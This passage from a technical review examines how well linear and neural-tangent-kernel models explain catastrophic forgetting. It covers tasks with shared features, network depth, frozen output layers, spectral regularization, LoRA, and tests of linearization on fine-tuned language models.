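where $f_i(x)$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present, $\phi_i$ is the vector that encodes it, and $w$ is a readout. The output is linear in the feature activations, but training changes both $w$ and the vectors $\phi_i$, so the tangent features are not fixed.

Performance on a task can drop in two ways in this model. A feature vector can lose capacity, by shrinking or by turning towards other vectors so that no linear readout can separate them cleanly, and a new readout cannot restore that capacity. The vector can also change but stay readable, in which case the old readout misreads it but a new one can fix the error. The capacity of feature $i$ is $(\phi_i\cdot\phi_i)^2/\sum_j(\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2$. Two perpendicular vectors have a capacity of 1 each. Two vectors of length 1 at 60° have 0.8 each, and if one of them shrinks to half its length,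 its capacity falls to 0.5.

During training on a new task, an average gradient step of size $\eta$ changes each vector by

$$\Delta\phi_i=-\eta\;\mathbb E\big[(\hat y(x)-y(x))\,f_i(x)\big]\;w .$$

If feature $i$ never appears in the new task, its vector does not change, so tasks with separate features do not interfere with each other. This agrees with the linear result for orthogonal inputs. Weight decay would still erode unused features, however, because it shrinks all weights.

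Masip and colleagues tested the model on five tasks, with 80 features encoded in 20 dimensions and new readouts for each task. They measured the fraction of its original performance that each task lost. Tasks with separate features lost almost nothing. When tasks shared all their features, the fraction lost was 0.33 if the features had opposite meanings in the new task, 0.36 if they were uninformative, and 0.21 if they had identical meanings.

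The last figure differs from the linear result, where repeating a noiseless task does no harm if the inputs span the same directions. Here the new task made the shared vectors longer, so the old readouts, which had been fitted to shorter vectors, overshot. Refitting the readouts recovered nearly all of the loss.

Masip and colleagues also applied these ideas to a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two categories, each with its own output layer. They tracked the five most important features of each task with a crosscoder, a tool that finds features shared by several versions of a network. These features mostly shrank after their task ended, while their overlap stayed stable. Rebuilding the readouts from the changed vectors restored accuracy on the first task but barely helped the others, which suggests lost capacity. They call the experiment preliminary, and the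 crosscoder only approximates a network's real features.

### Depth

Studies that let the weights move reach different conclusions about depth from studies that hold the features fixed. Masip and colleagues added linear layers to their encoder. The deeper model could not compute anything new, but forgetting still rose, even between tasks with separate features. In the convergence bound of Schliserman and colleagues, $r$ grows in proportion to the number of layers but $G$ typically grows exponentially, so convergence slows with depth.

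Shan and colleagues found that infinitely wide networks with a shared readout forgot less after two tasks as they got deeper, up to nine hidden layers, because the tasks' relevant features overlapped less. Forgetting kept building up for longer in the deeper networks, however. Their theory captures how depth changes a network's initial features, but almost none of how it changes training. Experiments in which deeper networks forgot more suggest that depth's effect on training often matters more in practice.

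### What survives

These conclusions from linear models hold in the nonlinear models above, with small exceptions:

- Tasks that use separate features cause little or no forgetting.
- Tasks that need the same features for different answers interfere strongly.
- Partly similar tasks often cause more forgetting than identical or unrelated ones, though not in ReLU networks after long training.

These hold only near a joint solution:

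- Repeating jointly realizable tasks, in a cycle or at random, removes forgetting.
- Training on one task does not undo progress towards solving all of them.

These fail:

- Two jointly realizable tasks cannot keep erasing each other forever.
- Gradient descent and a vanishing penalty lead to the same weights.
- A model that could learn a task from scratch can also learn it after another one.
- Separate outputs prevent forgetting, once the hidden weights have to move.

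## Is the linear description accurate for fine-tuning pretrained models?

The linear description is exact when fine-tuning changes only a linear output layer. It is often a close approximation when the model stays near its pretrained behaviour, but it becomes inaccurate when training is long or changes the model a lot. Even where the approximation is close, it has predicted poorly which facts a language model will forget.

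Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained network, usually on a smaller dataset with a narrower purpose. The earlier theorems about wide networks start from random weights. Here we linearize around the pretrained weights, so the tangent features already contain what the network learned in pretraining. This makes the objection that lazy networks learn no features much weaker. A pretrained network also tends to make smaller errors on a new task, so its weights need to change less. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that a wide enough fully connected network also follows its linearization when training starts from pretrained weights. But practitioners fine-tune networks of fixed width, so experiments have to test whether the linear description is accurate for those networks.

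### Training only the output layer

Many practitioners freeze a pretrained network and train only a new output layer. If $\phi(x)$ is the vector the frozen network computes for an input $x$, the score for category $c$ is $w_c^\top\phi(x)$. Training $w_c$ with the squared loss is linear regression on $\phi(x)$, whatever the width of the frozen network, so the linear description holds without the NTK argument.

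Hidekel and Raviv checked their drift formula in this case. They split CIFAR-100 into 10 or 20 tasks and, before training on each new task, predicted the change in the old outputs. The cosine similarity between the predicted and actual changes was above 0.99996 on two frozen vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and DINOv2. On a frozen ResNet-18 it was 0.994, and they attribute the gap to training that had not fully converged. Since the formula is an identity here, the agreement mostly confirms that training converged.

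Even if linear regression is the right model, the best-known theorems about it may not apply. ViT-B/16 represents each image with 768 numbers, so each output has about 768 weights, while a tenth of CIFAR-100 contains 5,000 training images. Because 768 weights can't fit 5,000 arbitrary labels exactly, the tasks are not jointly realizable in general. If the images' features span all 768 directions, the best fit to the new task is also unique. Training to convergence then reaches the same weights whatever the model learned before, which erases every trace of the old tasks. In practice, the features vary so little in some directions that training takes very long to overwrite the weights there.

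### Forgetting along a few directions

The drift formula also describes the pattern of forgetting. Hidekel and Raviv collected the changes in all the old outputs into one vector and split it along the eigenvectors of the old task's kernel. On split MNIST and split CIFAR-10, between one and six eigenvectors accounted for 50 to 90% of the vector's squared length. The networks were small and trained from scratch, unlike the frozen transformers.

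A kernel with a few large eigenvalues would make almost any change look concentrated, so as a control they kept the same kernels and replaced the network's real error on the new task with a random error of the same size. On split MNIST, the participation ratio of the forgetting was 1.6 with the real error, meaning that it lay mostly along one or two of 500 directions, and 123 with the random error. The concentration therefore comes mainly from the error on the new task. A plausible reason is that every new image has the target 0 for every old category, so training repeatedly pushes down the same old scores.

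The number of exposed directions grows with the number of categories. With a frozen network and $C$ outputs, the kernel is $I_C\otimes G$, where $I_C$ is the identity matrix and $G$ holds the inner products between the images' features, so each eigenvalue of $G$ appears $C$ times. Hidekel and Raviv measured a participation ratio of about 2 to 3 for $G$, and its largest eigenvalue made up at least half of the sum of its eigenvalues. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, they estimate 100 to 240 exposed directions.

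Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, computed kernels for three language models, the largest being LLaMA-3-8B, using the output at one token position at a time. The sum of each kernel's eigenvalues was 1.5 to 5.2 times the largest eigenvalue, so a few directions dominated. *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024) found that simple low-rank patterns describe which old examples a model forgets when it learns particular new ones. Replaying old examples according to their predicted forgetting reduced the forgetting.

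### Using the formula to prevent forgetting

Hidekel and Raviv used the exposed directions to design a training method called spectral regularization. It stores some old examples and penalizes changes in the outputs on them, but only along the top eigenvectors of the old kernel. The table compares it with other methods on five tasks that share one output layer.

| Method | What it protects | Split MNIST: final accuracy | Forgetting (points) | Split CIFAR-10: final accuracy | Forgetting (points) |
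|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 19.7% | 99.6 | 17.5% | 85.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Important weights | 19.8% | 99.5 | 18.7% | 88.7 |
| Synaptic intelligence | Important weights | 22.2% | 96.4 | 17.8% | 85.5 |
| Replay | Stored examples | 56.7% | 53.3 | 21.5% | 82.7 |
| DER++ | Stored examples and outputs | 65.9% | 42.0 | 28.4% | 78.6 |
| Learning without forgetting | All output directions | 80.3% | 23.9 | 29.0% | 77.4 |
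| Spectral regularization | Top kernel directions | 77.9% | 11.3 | 32.0% | 51.6 |

Spectral regularization forgot least on both benchmarks, partly because it learned less. Forgetting here is averaged over the four earlier tasks, so the average accuracy just after learning each task equals the final accuracy plus four fifths of the forgetting. On split MNIST, this average is about 87% for spectral regularization and 99% for learning without forgetting. On split CIFAR-10, the averages are 73% and 91%. The final accuracies, which reflect both learning and forgetting, are much closer.

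The two methods that protect weights did almost nothing, and an experiment on MNIST shows how they fail. After training on a second set of digits, the network with elastic weight consolidation assigned 98.7% of the old digits to new categories. It could still tell most of the old digits apart, getting 84.4% right when it had to choose among the old categories only, but the scores for the new categories had risen above those for the old ones. With a separate output layer for each task, elastic weight consolidation reached 88.4% on split CIFAR-10, and the better of two spectral versions reached 86.3%. Much of the advantage in the table therefore depends on the shared output layer.

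The methods divided similarly on CIFAR-100 with a frozen ResNet-18. Elastic weight consolidation ended at 9.9%, close to the 10% maximum for a classifier that gets only the last of ten tasks right. Spectral regularization and learning without forgetting both ended near 40%.

### When the features move as well

Once training changes more than the output layer, the kernel drifts and the formula becomes an approximation. Hidekel and Raviv tracked the top eigenvectors of the first task's kernel as small networks learned four more tasks. The eigenvectors rotated by an average of 26° on split MNIST and 34° on split CIFAR-10, where the network was convolutional. A few rotated almost 90°.

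The formula became less useful as this stability fell. On MNIST, the size of the cross-task kernel had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the amount of forgetting across pairs of tasks. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was 0.36, which could be chance. The formula's cosine similarities were above 0.99 on both benchmarks, but cosine similarity compares only directions, so a prediction with the right direction and half the true size would still score 1.

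Hidekel and Raviv expect the formula to capture only part of the forgetting when a deep network is fully fine-tuned, because it cannot account for features that change during the new task. They did not test that case.

### Adapters and low-rank updates

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small number of new ones. An adapter is a small trainable module between frozen layers. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W+BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide, and trains only $A$ and $B$. The output is not linear in these new weights, so the linear description is again an approximation.

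Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Continual Learning*, applied kernel theory to this setting. They use the same task-by-task recursion as Bennani and colleagues, but give each task its own kernel, which partly accounts for features that change between tasks. In their bound, an old task's loss grows with the cross-task kernels of all the later tasks, as in linear regression. They conclude that more examples, more nearly orthogonal features for different tasks and a well-chosen penalty should all help. A method they built on these three ideas did well on standard benchmarks, but this is weak evidence for the linear description because orthogonal features could help a nonlinear network too.

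The main early test on language models measured the approximation itself. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per category. Eight of the tasks consistently met three criteria:

- Regression with the pretrained kernel reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance.
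- The linearized model achieved at least half of the improvement that fine-tuning did.
- The kernel's entries changed on average by less than twice their original size.

The last two thresholds are lenient. A linearized model can pass even if it misses half of the improvement, and a kernel can pass even if its typical entry has doubled. Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers.

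How closely the kernel matched fine-tuning depended heavily on the wording of the task. For sentiment analysis, the researchers added a phrase such as "It was" and compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". With 16 examples per category, the kernel reached 88.3% on one such task and fine-tuning reached 89.0%. For sorting questions by type, they added only a colon, and the kernel reached 56.0%, compared with 80.3% for fine-tuning.

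Their theory attributes the difference to the model's initial error. It assumes that as the pretrained model gets wider, its error on a naturally worded task shrinks to zero before any fine-tuning. The weights then need to change very little, so the linear approximation holds. A new output layer with random weights cannot meet this assumption, however good the pretrained model is.

Malladi and colleagues also proved that LoRA hardly changes the kernel. At the start of training, one of LoRA's two thin matrices is zero, so its tangent features are a random projection of the full network's. Random projections onto enough dimensions nearly preserve inner products, and the kernel consists of inner products of these features. The drift formula depends on the weights only through the kernel, so in this regime LoRA should cause about as much forgetting as full fine-tuning. In their review of earlier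 work, Su and Zhang (2026, *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*) note that experiments have found less forgetting with LoRA. Either the ranks in use are too low for the theorem to apply or the training is not in the kernel regime.

A penalty on distance from the pretrained weights should keep a model closer to its linearization. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) proves such a bound for the squared loss and tests the idea on RoBERTa with LoRA and the cross-entropy loss. On a sentiment task, a penalty of strength 10 cut the distance the weights moved from 2.52 to 0.34, and accuracy hardly changed (91.2% against 91.6%). But the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned and linearized models fell only from 2.79 to 2.30. A penalty of 0.1 also reduced the movement, but it increased the gap. The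 distance the weights move is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the approximation directly.

### Tests on large language models

The accuracy of the linear description depends heavily on the kind of fine-tuning. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, linearized public base language models and evaluated each linearization at the fine-tuned weights. They measured the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of the linearized model and those of the actual fine-tuned model. This divergence is zero if the predictions are identical.

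| Base model | Fine-tuned model | Training | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | Reinforcement learning | 0.042 |
| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B-Preview | Reinforcement learning | 0.052 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | Reinforcement learning | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | Reinforcement learning | 0.125 |
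| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supervised | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Supervised | 17.9 |

The reinforcement learning here rewards answers that a program can check, while supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. A divergence of 12.7 means that the linearized model typically gives the fine-tuned model's tokens probabilities hundreds of thousands of times too low. Two of the models started from Qwen3-8B-Base, yet their divergences differ by a factor of more than 400. Their training data also differed, so the training method may not fully explain the gap. A model that has barely changed will be close to its linearization anyway, and will have little forgetting to explain.

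Nguyen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model only on mathematics problems that were hard for it. As they extended training from 512 to 2,048 steps, the model gradually forgot how to solve easier problems, and the linear approximation also began to break down.

Other measurements suggest a very stable kernel. In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025), the kernel of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model kept a cosine similarity of about 0.998 or more with its initial value through 50 passes over a financial dataset. A cosine of 0.998 still allows a relative change of about 6%. Since a few large eigenvalues dominate such kernels, the relative change could also be larger in directions with small eigenvalues without lowering the cosine much. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) assumes a stable kernel in its theory, but supports that assumption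 only for limited amounts of training.

### Fast forgetting and slow forgetting

Whether the linear description applies may depend on the length of training. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar with several levels of rules, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of the rules. The models soon stopped producing the omitted rules but could still interpret them in a given text for far longer. The internal representations of the omitted rules decayed only after orders of magnitude more training.

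A linear model on fixed features accounts for the fast stage. It predicts that the time to suppress a rule grows like $m^{\ell/2}$, where $m$ is the number of rules kept per symbol and $\ell$ is the rule's level. With three rules kept, a level-4 rule should take about five times as long as a level-1 rule. When Luo and colleagues rescaled time by this factor, the curves for all four levels overlapped.

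The slow stage, in which representations decay, comes from random noise in the weight updates, which the linear model leaves out. Its length is proportional to the inverse square of the learning rate, while the length of the fast stage, suppression, is proportional to the inverse. With a learning rate ten times lower, suppression therefore takes ten times as many steps and the decay takes a hundred times as many, so fixed features remain a good description for longer. Pulling the weights towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the decay. Luo and colleagues saw a similar separation in a model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one.

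### Accurate locally, wrong about forgetting

Su and Zhang tested whether an accurate first-order model can predict forgetting. They trained language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on one set of facts, then used LoRA and plain stochastic gradient descent to train them on other facts. For each fact in the first set, they tracked the margin, which is the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the most likely alternative. They counted a fact as forgotten when its margin fell below zero.

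Their first-order model is more flexible than a linearization at the starting weights. They ran the training once, made small changes to the weights along eight directions at various points, and recorded how the margins responded. The model's predictions for new weight changes had a correlation of 0.974 to 0.998 with the measured responses. They then used the model to make five predictions about forgetting, all of which failed the success criteria they had set in advance. In one, a score for ranking facts by prediction error had a correlation of 0.64 with that error on earlier facts but only 0.08 on new ones.

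The first-order approximation fails because fine-tuning moves the weights too far. In the smallest model, it had been tested only for weight changes of up to 0.08, where its error was already 37%. Forgetting a typical fact takes a change of about 1.4, and the noise of a 40-step run alone moves the weights by about 0.77, so every run leaves the tested range.

They had more success with a weaker aim, an upper limit on the probability that a fact's margin comes close to zero. Let $a$ be the smallest distance between the margin and a boundary just above zero during the first run. Let $V$ be the estimated variance from the random order of the examples, $c$ the largest possible effect of one step, and $R$ a limit on how much the measured responses change during training. For the first-order model, the probability is at most

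$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-R)^2}{2\,\big(V+c\,(a-R)/3\big)}\right),\qquad R<a .$$

With $a=1$, $V=0.1$ and $c=0.05$, the limit is 1.4% if the responses never change. If $R=0.5$ it rises to 32%.

Setting $R$ to zero assumes fixed responses. That version of the bound classified 81% of the facts as safe but failed in 14 of 112 conditions, and every fact on which it failed had $R\ge a$. The full bound classified only 24% as safe and never failed. No fact with $R<a$ was forgotten in any test run. Su and Zhang noticed the role of $R$ after seeing part of the data, then confirmed the full bound in 43 new conditions, but these included only three facts on which the simpler version failed. These results come from runs of 40 or 80 steps without Adam, the optimizer most people use for language models. Under Adam, the responses stopped being proportional to the nudges after about ten steps.

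### Cross-entropy, long sequences and large changes

Hidekel and Raviv's closed formula requires the squared loss, but most fine-tuning uses cross-entropy. This matters little if the network is frozen, because training the output layer is then logistic regression, and the theorems about linear classifiers apply instead of those about regression. For a language model, the formula's error term has no closed form, and the model's tens of thousands of outputs interact through the probabilities. In *Continual learning with the neural tangent ensemble*, Benjamin, Pehle and Daruwalla (2024) found a training rule for lazy classifiers that gives the same result regardless of the order of the data. They did not try it on pretrained networks, and on ordinary networks trained from scratch it failed once the gradients drifted from their initial values.

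People most need to forecast forgetting when fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour a lot. The clearest evidence about such changes comes from the supervised models in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, where the linearization did not even reproduce the model it was meant to approximate.

For long sequences of tasks, Hidekel and Raviv have no formula that covers more than one step, and they note that errors in the old task's kernel build up. One could linearize again after each task, but the theorems about repeated tasks assume one fixed set of features and use the single offline solution for those features as a reference. Linearizing again changes the features, so the offline solution can change after every task.
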